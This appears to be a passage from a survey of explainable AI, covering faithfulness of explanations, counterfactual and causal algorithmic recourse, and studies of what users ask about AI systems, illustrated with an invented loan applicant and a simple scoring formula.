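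Astrology is a hard case for this view, as it was for van Fraassen's. Suppose the relatives of a coma patient believe in astrology and ask why a model predicted that he won't recover. Suppose also that the explanation only has to help them tell a coherent story about his illness, true or not. Nyrup and Robinson accept that the position of the stars would then be a good explanation. They reply that this situation is unusual, because people nearly always want a story that is at least partly true, and that giving relatives a story that is merely coherent would arguably be paternalistic and potentially manipulative.

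This reply handles astrology better than it handles the lender. A lender may want fewer complaints, and a letter that falsely blames "unstable employment" might achieve that. Nyrup and Robinson can object that the lender has chosen the wrong purpose, but the letter's falsehood counts against it only if truth is already among the purposes. Anyone who uses their definition should therefore name purposes that a false explanation would defeat, such as predicting, checking and contesting. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) summarises a later version of the framework, which treats explaining as an interaction whose quality depends on faithfulness as well as on people's goals, tools and contexts.

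### Keeping faithfulness separate

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) think researchers should assess faithfulness without involving the reader. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, their word for persuasiveness. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to judge faithfulness, because people can't see what the model did and can only judge whether the explanation matches what they expected. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Doctors would prefer a heatmap that marks the lungs to one that marks the label, but only the second is faithful. If researchers chose their methods by doctors' approval, they would end up with explanations that hide errors like this one.

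Faithfulness is harder to judge without considering the reader when an explanation has to be shorter than the model. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that such explanations won't be perfectly faithful, and they want a graded measure of whether a method is faithful enough to be useful. But how much is enough depends on who is using the explanation. A one-point error makes no difference to Ana, who scored 12, but it could matter a great deal to an applicant who scored 19.5. Researchers can measure the error without considering the reader, but they have to consider the reader when deciding how much error to allow.

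Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that whether something counts as an explanation doesn't depend on its audience. One of the four accounts they use is Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's from the 1940s, in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For a neural network, the weights serve as the law, Ana's file supplies the facts, and her score follows from the two. If someone replaces one law with a hundred laws that together imply it, the deduction is harder to follow but still valid, so it is still an explanation. Complexity therefore makes a model harder to understand but no less explainable. People who demand explainable AI really want interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

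On this view, the lender has already explained its decision to Ana, which sounds wrong. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network's weights amount to a law, and they object that the account has little to do with what XAI researchers do. Erasmus and colleagues could answer the first point by using one of their other accounts, such as explanation by mechanism. Both sides agree that the list is faithful and that Ana can't use it, so much of their dispute is about whether to call it an explanation. The wording still matters where the law entitles people to an explanation, and the EU's highest court has ruled that an algorithm alone isn't one.

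Erasmus and colleagues start with the full explanation and derive a readable one from it, which makes it possible to trace what was lost. A pragmatist starts instead with the reader's purpose and might never look at the full explanation.

### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that this problem is avoidable for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be an equivalent model, so the lender could use it instead. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, Ana can't tell whether her case is in the other 10 percent. Rudin therefore wants lenders, courts and hospitals to use models that people can follow directly, which she argues are often just as accurate. Similarly, *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*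 (2023) ties a model's interpretability to how well a given person can understand its decision process from the model alone.

The lender's original formula is a model of this kind, so it is a faithful account of itself. But a simple model doesn't always make sense. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives the example of a rule on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The rule is easy to apply, but it contradicts what people know about the weather. A model with simple steps can also need a long explanation. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) that the complete explanation of an accurate interpretable model would usually be too much for a person to take in.

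Even a simple, sensible model leaves some questions unanswered, as the loan officer and the developer found with the lender's formula. Rudin argues well against unfaithful explanations, but avoiding them doesn't ensure that an explanation answers the reader's question.

### A dilemma about fake reviews

Lenders can often use a simple formula, but programs that judge text rarely can. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of why a program had labelled an online product review as fake or genuine. They first interviewed ten people about how they spot fakes. The interviewees looked at things such as personal detail, emotional tone and the reviewer's motives. The researchers then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and give its reasons in those terms.

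In a side-by-side comparison, 166 online shoppers rated these written reasons against a standard alternative, which highlights the words that contributed most to a classifier's decision. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), the average ratings were 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness.

Naveed and colleagues see a dilemma between explanations that are faithful to the model but mean nothing to shoppers, and explanations that make sense to shoppers while nobody knows whether they describe what the model did. Faithful explanations can fail because fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words look arbitrary. Naveed and colleagues reject the idea that this is an ordinary trade-off, because the first kind of explanation is judged against the model and the second against the world in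 which people make decisions. They propose "double accountability", which means that an explanation should fit both the model's procedure and the evidence in the review, and that researchers should test for both.

The study measured only what the shoppers thought of the explanations, not whether either kind was faithful. The two kinds also described different programs, since the highlighted words came from a separate classifier. ChatGPT classified every review in the test correctly, so the shoppers never saw a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Their ratings were so closely correlated (about 0.99 for understandability and satisfaction) that they mostly reflect one strong general preference.

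So the study shows that shoppers prefer the readable account, but not that readability comes at the expense of faithfulness. With the lender's original formula, "Your two open loans lowered your score by eight points" is both faithful and readable, because Ana already has words for the model's inputs. The two goals conflict when the inputs are things she has no words for.

### When simplification misleads

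Any readable explanation of a complex model omits something, and whoever writes it can choose what to omit. Mattioli and colleagues mention the risk of "fairwashing", in which a simplified explanation makes a model look fairer than it is.

The philosopher Will Fleisher nevertheless defends simplified explanations by comparing them to idealised models in science. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with a model in which molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but the model still helps people understand why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside, because the size and attraction of the molecules hardly affect this. Fleisher argues that an explanation of an AI system can likewise misrepresent the system in some respects and still give people a real understanding of it.

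That seems right, but physicists know when the gas model stops working, and Ana doesn't know when the lender's does. Suppose the original formula gave no further points for income above 6,000 euros a month. The lender tells Ana that every extra thousand euros adds two points, which is a good approximation near her income of 4,000. If she wants to know whether a raise of 500 euros would help her score, this gives her the right answer. If she wants to know what income would get her the loan, she will calculate 8,000 euros, but at that income she would score only 16 and be refused again. The simplification is harmless for the first question but misleading for the second. The lender could fix this by adding "up to 6,000 euros".

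Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose a different rule in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*: a simplified explanation may be less complete, but not less correct. This rule would require the lender to add the limit. But it would also allow a letter that mentions only Ana's open loans, and by the rules of conversation that Hilton described, she would wrongly take them to be the main reason. To judge whether a simplification is acceptable, one has to check what people conclude from it.

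### Testing explanations by prediction

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for the explanations language models give of their own answers. It is based on the principle that people who have read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting what the model does in similar cases.

In one of their tasks, a language model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then sees another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. It predicts what the first model will answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

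(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 of the 30 available percentage points, so the score is 30 percent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11 to 37 percent. The average score was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6 percent, and highest for diabetes, at 43 percent. Scores fell short partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor would have scored only 78 percent, but the actual score was 36 percent.

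Between 6 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack. But the substitutes still scored about nine-tenths as high, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply without access to how the first one reached its answer. A high score shows that an explanation is a good guide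 to a model's behaviour, but not that it describes the model's reasoning.

The score also depends on who makes the predictions. Ana's list of 10,601 numbers would score close to zero if she made the predictions and 100 percent if a computer did. So this test measures faithfulness and comprehensibility together. Mayne and colleagues' results apply to readers that are language models.

### How long an explanation should be

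An older test of faithfulness inserts a word into a text and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the word. In one example from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a model had to say whether a text implied that a man was outdoors. The text described him sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. When the researchers inserted "greyish" to describe the building, the model switched from "can't tell" to "yes", but its explanation didn't mention the word.

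A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Newer versions prevent this by measuring the correlation between the words that changed the answer and the words the explanation mentions. But Siegel and colleagues show that the result still depends heavily on how wordy the explanations are.

Suppose researchers insert 1,000 words, and 100 of them change the model's answer. Short explanations mention 40 of those 100, along with 45 of the 900 that made no difference. Long explanations mention 90 of the 100, but also 450 of the 900. The long explanations score higher on the older test (90 percent to 40), while the short ones score higher on the correlation test (0.38 to 0.24). Neither result settles which explanations are more faithful, because the long ones omit fewer of the words that mattered but include more that didn't.

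Siegel and colleagues address this by asking each model for both short and long explanations and combining the results into one score. A score of 0.5 means the explanations carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 is perfect. The invented model would get 0.78. Across 75 real models, larger and more capable ones scored better on every measure. Mayne and colleagues found no such trend among the leading commercial models, and suggest that size stops mattering once a model reaches a fairly modest level of ability.

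Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, asked how detailed a text has to be to convey a formula faithfully. One language model described a formula in words, and another tried to reconstruct it from the description alone. The description passed if the reconstructed formula's results stayed within a small tolerance of the original's on 200 test inputs. If it failed, the first model tried again with more detail. The five levels of detail ranged from a sentence about the overall trend to a full account of every term.

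Of 250 attempts, 84 percent eventually passed, and 57 percent did so by the second level, which asks for surprisingly little, only each term and the direction of its effect. Nobody could work out the lender's penalty of four points from "open loans lower the score", so many of these descriptions probably contained more numbers than the instructions asked for. The formulas were also short, and one was just the product of two inputs. When a reconstruction failed, the second model could see how large its error was and try again, but Ana wouldn't get that help from a letter.

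The test also required the whole formula, but most readers need only part of it. Ana could find out what would get her the loan without learning how many points she gets for her income.

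## The theory of actionable explanation

An actionable explanation lists changes Ana can make that would get her the loan. Computer scientists first looked for the smallest change to an applicant's data that would reverse the decision. They then restricted the search to changes people can make, and later tried to account for what else those changes would affect.

### The nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals with the same kind of software that trains a model. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs come out right. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, looking for the x′ that solves:

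min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the person's real input, which for Ana is 4 (thousand euros), 4 (years) and 2 (loans)
- x′ is the altered input
- f is the model, so f(x′) is the score for the altered input
- y′ is the target score, here 20
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs
- λ sets how heavily a missed target counts

The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and tries again until the score is close enough to the target. The distance is a sum over the features, which the letter k numbers:

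d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical applicant is from the median on feature k. Dividing by it puts euros, years and loans on a common scale. This kind of sum also tends to favour changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose the deviation is 2,000 euros for income, one year for payment history and one loan for open loans. Repaying both loans then has a distance of 2/1 = 2, earning 8,000 euros has a distance of 4,000/2,000 = 2, and repaying one loan and earning 6,000 euros has a distance of 1 + 1 = 2. All three would bring Ana to exactly 20 points, and the formula ranks them equally. If incomes varied twice as much among the lender's applicants, the search would return the raise to 8,000 euros, although it would be no easier for Ana to get.

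Running the search from several random starting points can produce different answers, which the lender could offer as alternatives. Repaying both loans is sufficient for Ana's approval, but if the letter mentioned nothing else, she might think it was necessary. Offering alternatives helps prevent this misreading. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient ones.

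Some explanations can't be used as advice. Wachter and colleagues tried their search on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one black student, the smallest change that would give an average prediction was to score 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and to be white. An auditor would learn that the network's predictions depend on race, but the student couldn't act on the explanation.

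### The cheapest feasible action

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, searched only among changes that a person could make:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

- x is the list of the person's features
- a is an action, which lists the change to each feature (repaying both loans is 0, 0, −2)
- f is the model's decision, +1 for approval and −1 for refusal
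- A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with features x
- cost(a; x) is the effort of the action, which is zero for doing nothing and never falls as the change gets larger

Whoever defines A(x) decides which changes count as possible. For a fixed feature, such as being over 50, the only permitted change is zero. Other features can change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but can't lose one. The number of credit cards can go up or down but must stay a whole number. To measure the cost of a change, Ustun and colleagues suggest comparing the person's percentile in the population before and after it.

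For a linear model like the lender's, standard optimisation software either finds the easiest action that would reverse the decision or proves that no permitted action would. The software took less than a tenth of a second in their tests. It can also produce what they call a flipset, a list of alternative changes that would each reverse the decision.

A linear model gives everyone recourse if it uses only features that people can change and doesn't give everybody the same answer. A single feature that people can't change can be enough to deny some of them recourse. Making the model transparent doesn't prevent this. If a lender published a scoring formula that took 30 points off anyone over 60, older applicants would know why they had almost no chance of a loan, but they couldn't change their age.

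### Actions with side effects

Ana finds a job that pays 8,000 euros a month. The lender had correctly told her that this income would get her approved if everything else stayed the same. But the job is in another town, so she takes out a loan for a car. She now has three open loans and scores 16 + 12 − 12 = 16, so the lender refuses her again.

The counterfactual correctly described the formula, but it was bad advice because Ana couldn't raise her income without changing something else. With the car loan, she would also have to repay one of her older loans, or find a job that paid 10,000 euros.

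Side effects can help people too. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine someone with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The model approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and this person's total is $25,000 too low. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 percent of their salary, a raise will also increase the balance, so a smaller raise is enough.

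Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest intervention in a structural causal model of the person's features:

minimise cost(A; x), subject to h(x\*) ≠ h(x) and x\* = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

- x is the person's present features, and h is the lender's model
- A is a set of interventions, such as "set the salary to $85,000"
- F is the set of equations that produce the features from one another and from background factors
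- F⁻¹(x) is those equations run backwards, to find this person's background factors
- F_A is the equations after the intervention, with the new value in place of the old equation for whatever the person sets
- x\* is the features the person ends up with

The interventions also have to be feasible, and x\* has to be plausible. In the example, the balance is 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects this person's balance. Solving for U gives 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. With a salary of $85,000, the balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, instead of $25,000.

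They prove that changing only the features a counterfactual names will generally lead to the predicted result only if those features don't affect any others. They also compared ordinary counterfactuals with the causal method on 50 people whom a model had rated as credit risks. Acting on ordinary counterfactuals required 39 percent more effort on average for one type of model and 65 percent more for another. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years, whereas the causal method had him wait one year and ask for $800 less.

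The causal method couldn't have done worse in this comparison, because it minimises the same cost over a wider choice of actions. The size of its advantage depends on how the researchers measured cost and on causal equations they estimated by fitting straight lines to four features.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and aren't needed to find mistakes in a file. If one of Ana's loans is a clerical error, correcting it won't change her income. The same counterfactual can therefore be useful to the loan officer but misleading to Ana. *From Explanation to Recommendation* makes a similar distinction, arguing that recourse is a problem of recommending actions, not explaining decisions.

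Lenders will rarely know the full causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without that model, and a method that gives recourse with high probability if one knows which features affect which. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses the case where even these relationships are uncertain.

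### Why a list of reasons isn't advice

US lenders have to give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, and many choose the reasons by taking the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, show that these lists often contain nothing that would help. They propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead:

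μ_j(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ A_j(x))

Here A_j(x) is the set of feasible changes to feature j, along with anything else those changes cause. The score is the share of these changes that would lead to approval.

Suppose Ana needs the loan within six months, before she completes another year of on-time payment. She could earn up to 9,000 euros, in steps of a thousand, or repay one or both loans:

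| Feature | SHAP share | Values within reach | Values that win approval | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | +2 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 8, 9 | 2/5 |
| Payment history | −6 | none | none | 0 |
| Open loans | −4 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

A list of reasons for the refusal would start with payment history, which Ana can't improve in time, and leave out income, although a large enough raise would get her the loan.

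The score treats every value within reach as equally likely, so it isn't Ana's chance of success. If we assumed she could earn up to 12,000 euros, the score for income would rise to 5/8, but she would be no more likely to get a raise.

Cheon and colleagues tested lists of four reasons on a home-equity lending dataset of 5,842 people. With a logistic regression model, 92.7 percent of the LIME lists and 77.3 percent of the SHAP lists contained no feature that could gain the applicant approval on its own. This was partly because of the model, since only 41 percent of refused applicants could have gained approval by changing a single feature, and no list could have named such a feature for the rest. But SHAP lists named one for only 22.7 percent of applicants, and excluding unchangeable features raised this to just 29.7 percent.

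Naming the right feature may not be enough either. In another dataset, one applicant was using 99 percent of their available credit. Reducing this to 66 percent would have won approval, but reducing it to 55 percent wouldn't have. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have won approval was a drop of at least $581. If "monthly income" had simply been listed as a reason, this applicant would probably have tried to earn more.

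### Proving that nothing would help

A failed search doesn't prove that a person has no recourse, because the search may have missed something. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, instead list every input that the person could reach:

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

They then run the model on the whole list. If the model approves any input, the person has recourse. If it approves none, this proves that the person has no recourse only if the list is complete; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

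An applicant has no loans, no payment record and an income of 2,000 euros, and could earn at most 5,000 within a year. New loans would only lower the score, so that leaves eight combinations to check, from four possible incomes and either zero or one year of payment. The best combination scores 10 + 3 = 13, so the lender will refuse this applicant whatever they do in the next year.

Checking the best case would have been enough for the lender's formula. In a complex model, an apparent improvement can lower the score, so every combination has to be checked. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Kothari and colleagues keep this number manageable by splitting the features into groups that can change independently and by dividing quantities such as income into bands.

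On the same home-equity data, they found that 22.2 percent of the people a logistic regression model refused had no recourse. For two more complex models of about equal accuracy, the figures were 22.3 and 31.3 percent. A lender could therefore leave fewer people without recourse by choosing a different model, with little or no loss of accuracy.

They also checked the advice from existing tools. DiCE recommended impossible changes to 42.1 percent of the people refused by one of the complex models. For another 21.1 percent, it found nothing even though a workable action existed. The program by Ustun and colleagues made recourse look possible for about 99 percent of applicants when it enforced only simple limits, such as whole numbers and one-way changes. It did not enforce limits that connect features. For example, nobody can add two years to their account history without getting two years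 older.

A proof of this kind is therefore only as reliable as the limits it assumes. Kothari and colleagues used limits that nobody could dispute and that apply to everyone, so finding that no action could change a person's decision is strong evidence against a model. Finding that some action could change it is much weaker evidence in the model's favor, because an action that is possible in principle may be out of reach for a particular person.

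When nothing the applicant could do would change the decision, Cheon and colleagues suggest that the lender withhold the usual list of reasons and notify the developers or a regulator. This would avoid giving the applicant false hope, but it seems wrong to inform the developers or a regulator and not the applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that knowing a refusal depended on something outside their control can lead an applicant to contest it.

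### Why recourse matters

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) describes someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal upsets the whole plan. People who can't count on overcoming such setbacks have little reason to make long-term plans.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a robust good, which provides a benefit as things are and would still provide it if things were different. Friendship is one of Pettit's examples, because a friend would go on helping you if your luck changed. If the lender happened to change its mind about Ana, she would get the loan but still lack recourse. To have recourse, she must be able to rely on finding a way to reverse harmful decisions, including future ones. She can then plan years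 ahead and trust the institutions her plans depend on.

This argument is based on the benefits of recourse. Another argument, for people who prefer Kant's ethics, is that human dignity rests on the ability to choose goals and direct one's own life, and that recourse helps to protect this ability.

The argument is strongest when one organisation controls access to something important. If Ana could easily borrow elsewhere, she wouldn't need recourse from this lender to carry on with her plans. But lenders that use the same credit records may all refuse her for the same reason.

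The argument also requires a way for Ana to appeal if the refusal is due to an error, so Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want letters to explain both how to appeal and what to change. They also want people to be able to act on someone else's behalf, as when relatives argue with an insurer for a hospital patient who is too ill to do so. Some advice may be better left unsaid. For example, telling a would-be pilot with poor eyesight to have risky surgery implies that those who decline have only themselves to blame.

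### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions behind explanations that pick out a few features:

- each change to a feature corresponds to something a person can do
- the spread of the data shows which changes are equally large
- the rest of the person's life has no bearing on the advice
- the model stays the same, rewards every step in the recommended direction, and has only two possible outcomes

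They show that one action can change several features, using the example of a lender that looks at income and length of employment. An applicant who needs a higher income might move to a better-paid job, but this resets the length of employment, so the lender refuses again. Waiting for a raise in the old job would have improved both features. A causal model can account for this if its designers have thought of the actions people might take.

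Replacing the spread of the data with the cost to the applicant is a sensible answer to the second assumption, but costs differ from person to person. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano note that using the average cost favours the majority over people in unusual situations. Costs also depend on the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job won't stay in the old one just to improve a credit score.

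One response is to personalise the advice, which is the subject of *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026). But to do that well, the lender might need to know about Ana's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her choices. People benefit from telling their lawyers private things, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests. A lender has no such duty and could steer Ana towards the loan with the most profitable interest rate.

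Letting Ana choose from a list of options avoids most of this, since she knows her own circumstances. But a long enough list would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

### When the model changes

Suppose Ana spends six months repaying both loans. Meanwhile, the lender updates its model after a rise in defaults and now requires 22 points. Ana has followed the advice exactly, but she has only 20 points, so the lender refuses her again.

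Robust recourse is advice that would still work after a small change to the model. For Ana, it might be to repay both loans and also earn 5,000 euros more, which would raise her score to 22. If the lender left the threshold at 20, her effort to get the raise would have been unnecessary.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects that this approach puts the whole burden on the applicant. It also shows that robust advice tends to push everyone towards the behaviour of the majority and can make existing disparities worse. It proposes sharing the burden by using model multiplicity, the fact that different models can often perform about equally well. For instance, a lender choosing between several good updates to its model could pick one that still approves applicants who followed its earlier advice.

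According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues go further and want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. If Ana made the changes, the lender would have to approve her even if it had since replaced the model. This moves the risk to the lender, which might have to lend to people it now expects to default. An expiry date would limit that risk, and the letter that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose includes one.

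Ana's circumstances may also change between applications. Karimi and colleagues' calculation assumes that her background factors stay the same. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) allow some of these factors, such as health or luck, to change while others persist. When the researchers have records of the same people before and after they acted, they can use them to test their statistical assumptions.

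### Better scores without better borrowers

Ana could also borrow from her brother to repay both loans. Her score would rise to 20, but she would owe as much as before. If many applicants did this, the number of open loans would stop predicting who repays. The lender would have to retrain its model, and the old advice would no longer work.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model this cycle for linear scores. They assume that the lender recommends whichever action gives the applicant the largest gain in score after subtracting its cost. If the cost rises with the square of the change, the best action is:

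a\* = (κ/2) × C⁻¹ G w

- w is the list of the model's weights
- G describes how a change in one feature affects the others
- C contains the costs of changing each feature
- κ sets how strongly people respond

When the features don't affect one another and each has its own cost, the recommended change to a feature is κ × weight / (2 × cost). If two features have the same weight and one has a quarter of the other's cost, the recommended change to it is four times as large. The formula doesn't include whether a change would make anyone more likely to repay, so the advice can favor low-cost ways of gaming the model over real improvements.

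Their remedy is for the lender to estimate how people's features and ability to repay would change if they followed the advice, retrain the model on the result, and repeat until the weights stop changing. Avasarala and colleagues prove that the weights will stop changing if people's responses are weak enough and certain technical conditions hold. In tests on real and partly simulated credit data, models that accounted for these causal effects gave people less reason to change features that don't affect repayment.

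It isn't always clear what counts as gaming, though. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a hiring tool that favoured applicants named Jared, and suggest that an African-American job-seeker may be justified in changing their name to be assessed fairly. Changing a name doesn't make anyone better at a job, but the fault is in a model that takes names into account.

Avasarala and colleagues also assume that everyone does what the lender recommends, but Ana might misunderstand the letter, not believe it, or decide that the loan isn't worth the effort. The mathematics can show that an action would work if she took it, but not whether she will understand or follow the advice. Even the researchers' measure of how hard she would find an action is a guess. Finding out takes studies with real people, and only about one in three papers on counterfactual explanations includes one, according to a review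 cited in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025).

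## Interviews and surveys on what people ask

The applicant Ana and her questions are invented. To find out what real people ask about AI systems, researchers have interviewed users, run surveys and watched people work. Their findings depend partly on how they ask.

### The XAI question bank

The best-known collection is the XAI question bank, which Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) published in *Questioning the AI*. They worked out which questions each existing explanation method could answer, then showed these questions on cards to 20 designers and user researchers at IBM, whose products included tools for doctors, supply-chain managers and sales staff. The participants first listed the questions their own users asked, then said which cards applied.

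The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the bank's categories already covered 124 of them. The researchers dropped 22 of the other 46, such as a request to summarise an article, because they made sense only for a particular product. They used the rest to extend the bank, for instance with questions about how a system changes over time.

The table shows the nine main categories, each with a question someone like Ana might ask. The last column is based on a guide in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021).

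| Category | Sample question to the lender | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whose records did you train the model on? | a description of the data, including its gaps |
| Output | What does a score of 12 mean? | a description of the output and its proper use |
| Performance | How often does the model get it wrong? | accuracy figures, known weaknesses |
| How | How does the model score people in general? | overall feature importance, rules, a simplified decision tree |
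| Why | Why did I get this score? | LIME, SHAP, similar applicants with the same result |
| Why not | Why didn't you approve me? | changes that would lead to approval, typical approved applicants |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | counterfactuals |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting my result? | ranges or rules that guarantee the same result |
| What if | What if I repaid one loan? | the model's output for the changed file |

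The designers often ranked "why" at or near the top, and said users tended to ask it after a surprising result. One designer, who worked on a sales tool, was dissatisfied with LIME because it could identify a boot cut as the reason an item of clothing wouldn't sell, but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have done better.

Only three of the 170 questions were about what would change a result or leave it the same. The low number fits poorly with the assumption in research on recourse that people want to know this. But most of the products helped professionals with analysis and decisions, and a supply-chain manager isn't in Ana's position. Few commercial products offered counterfactuals at the time, so users may not have known they could ask for them. The designers thought counterfactuals could be useful.

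The study is limited because it relied on designers from one company reporting what other people ask, and because its categories reflect what existing methods could answer. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested the question bank on 12 art historians, who thought aloud while using an AI image search engine for their own research. They found 11 kinds of question that the bank lacked, such as what a button does, which museum a picture comes from and who built the system. The historians raised these questions as they worked, without being asked what they wanted explained. They needed to know what a button does, though it is debatable whether that calls for explainable AI or a better-designed button.

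### From questions to explanations

The 2021 paper turns the bank into a design process with four steps:

1. Designers ask users what they would want to know about the system, why, and what a good answer would look like.
2. They group the questions, choose which to answer first, and summarise what users expect of the answers.
3. Together with AI engineers, they match each group of questions to an explanation method.
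4. They build a first version, check it against users' expectations, and revise it.

Liao and colleagues collected 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses about a system that predicts which patients are at risk of an unplanned hospital stay. One participant asked only three, while another, who had worked with AI a great deal, asked 12. She wanted to know the main risk factors for a patient, what had worked for similar patients, and who was in the training data. She said she would be responsible for the outcome, so she needed to know when to rely on her own experience instead of the system.

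She also asked what she could adjust in a patient's care. The researchers classed this as a "how to be that" question, for which their guide suggests a counterfactual. But a counterfactual describes what would lower the *predicted* risk. If the model gives weight to past hospital stays, the counterfactual might be that the patient had fewer of them, which doesn't help her plan treatment. The guide also suggests counterfactuals for "why not" questions, where a similar problem arises because a counterfactual can name an input that already favoured the foil, like Ana's payment history at the second lender. Liao and colleagues call the guide only a suggestion, and these cases show why someone still has to check that the method answers the question.

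### What clinicians, job-seekers and engineers want

Clinicians often want help with the decision more than an explanation of the model. A designer of a clinical tool told Liao and colleagues that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it", and responded better when the tool showed them the conclusions of published studies of patients like theirs. Maia Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians wanted an AI's treatment recommendations compared with standard care, which was their foil in the terms of contrastive explanation.

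People affected by decisions ask about the institution as well as the model. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half considered an Austrian algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment, and the other half considered a wristband that detects falls among older people. Each participant had 30 minutes to question a researcher, the last 15 with a shortened version of the question bank, and then voted on whether to adopt the system.

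Participants asked 187 questions about the system's workings, 89 about its use in practice, 69 about its background and 43 about its data. The employment group wanted to know which facts about a person the algorithm considered and why the agency wanted it. One job-seeker asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" A job counsellor wanted to be sure there would still be room for conversation, because some clients open up only after several meetings. The wristband group mostly asked practical questions, such as whether you can shower while wearing it.

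The two groups clearly asked different things, but one was mainly job-seekers and counsellors and the other mainly retired people, so the study can't separate the effect of the system from the effect of who was asking. The vote also matters, because someone deciding whether a city should adopt an algorithm has different concerns from someone the algorithm has just assessed.

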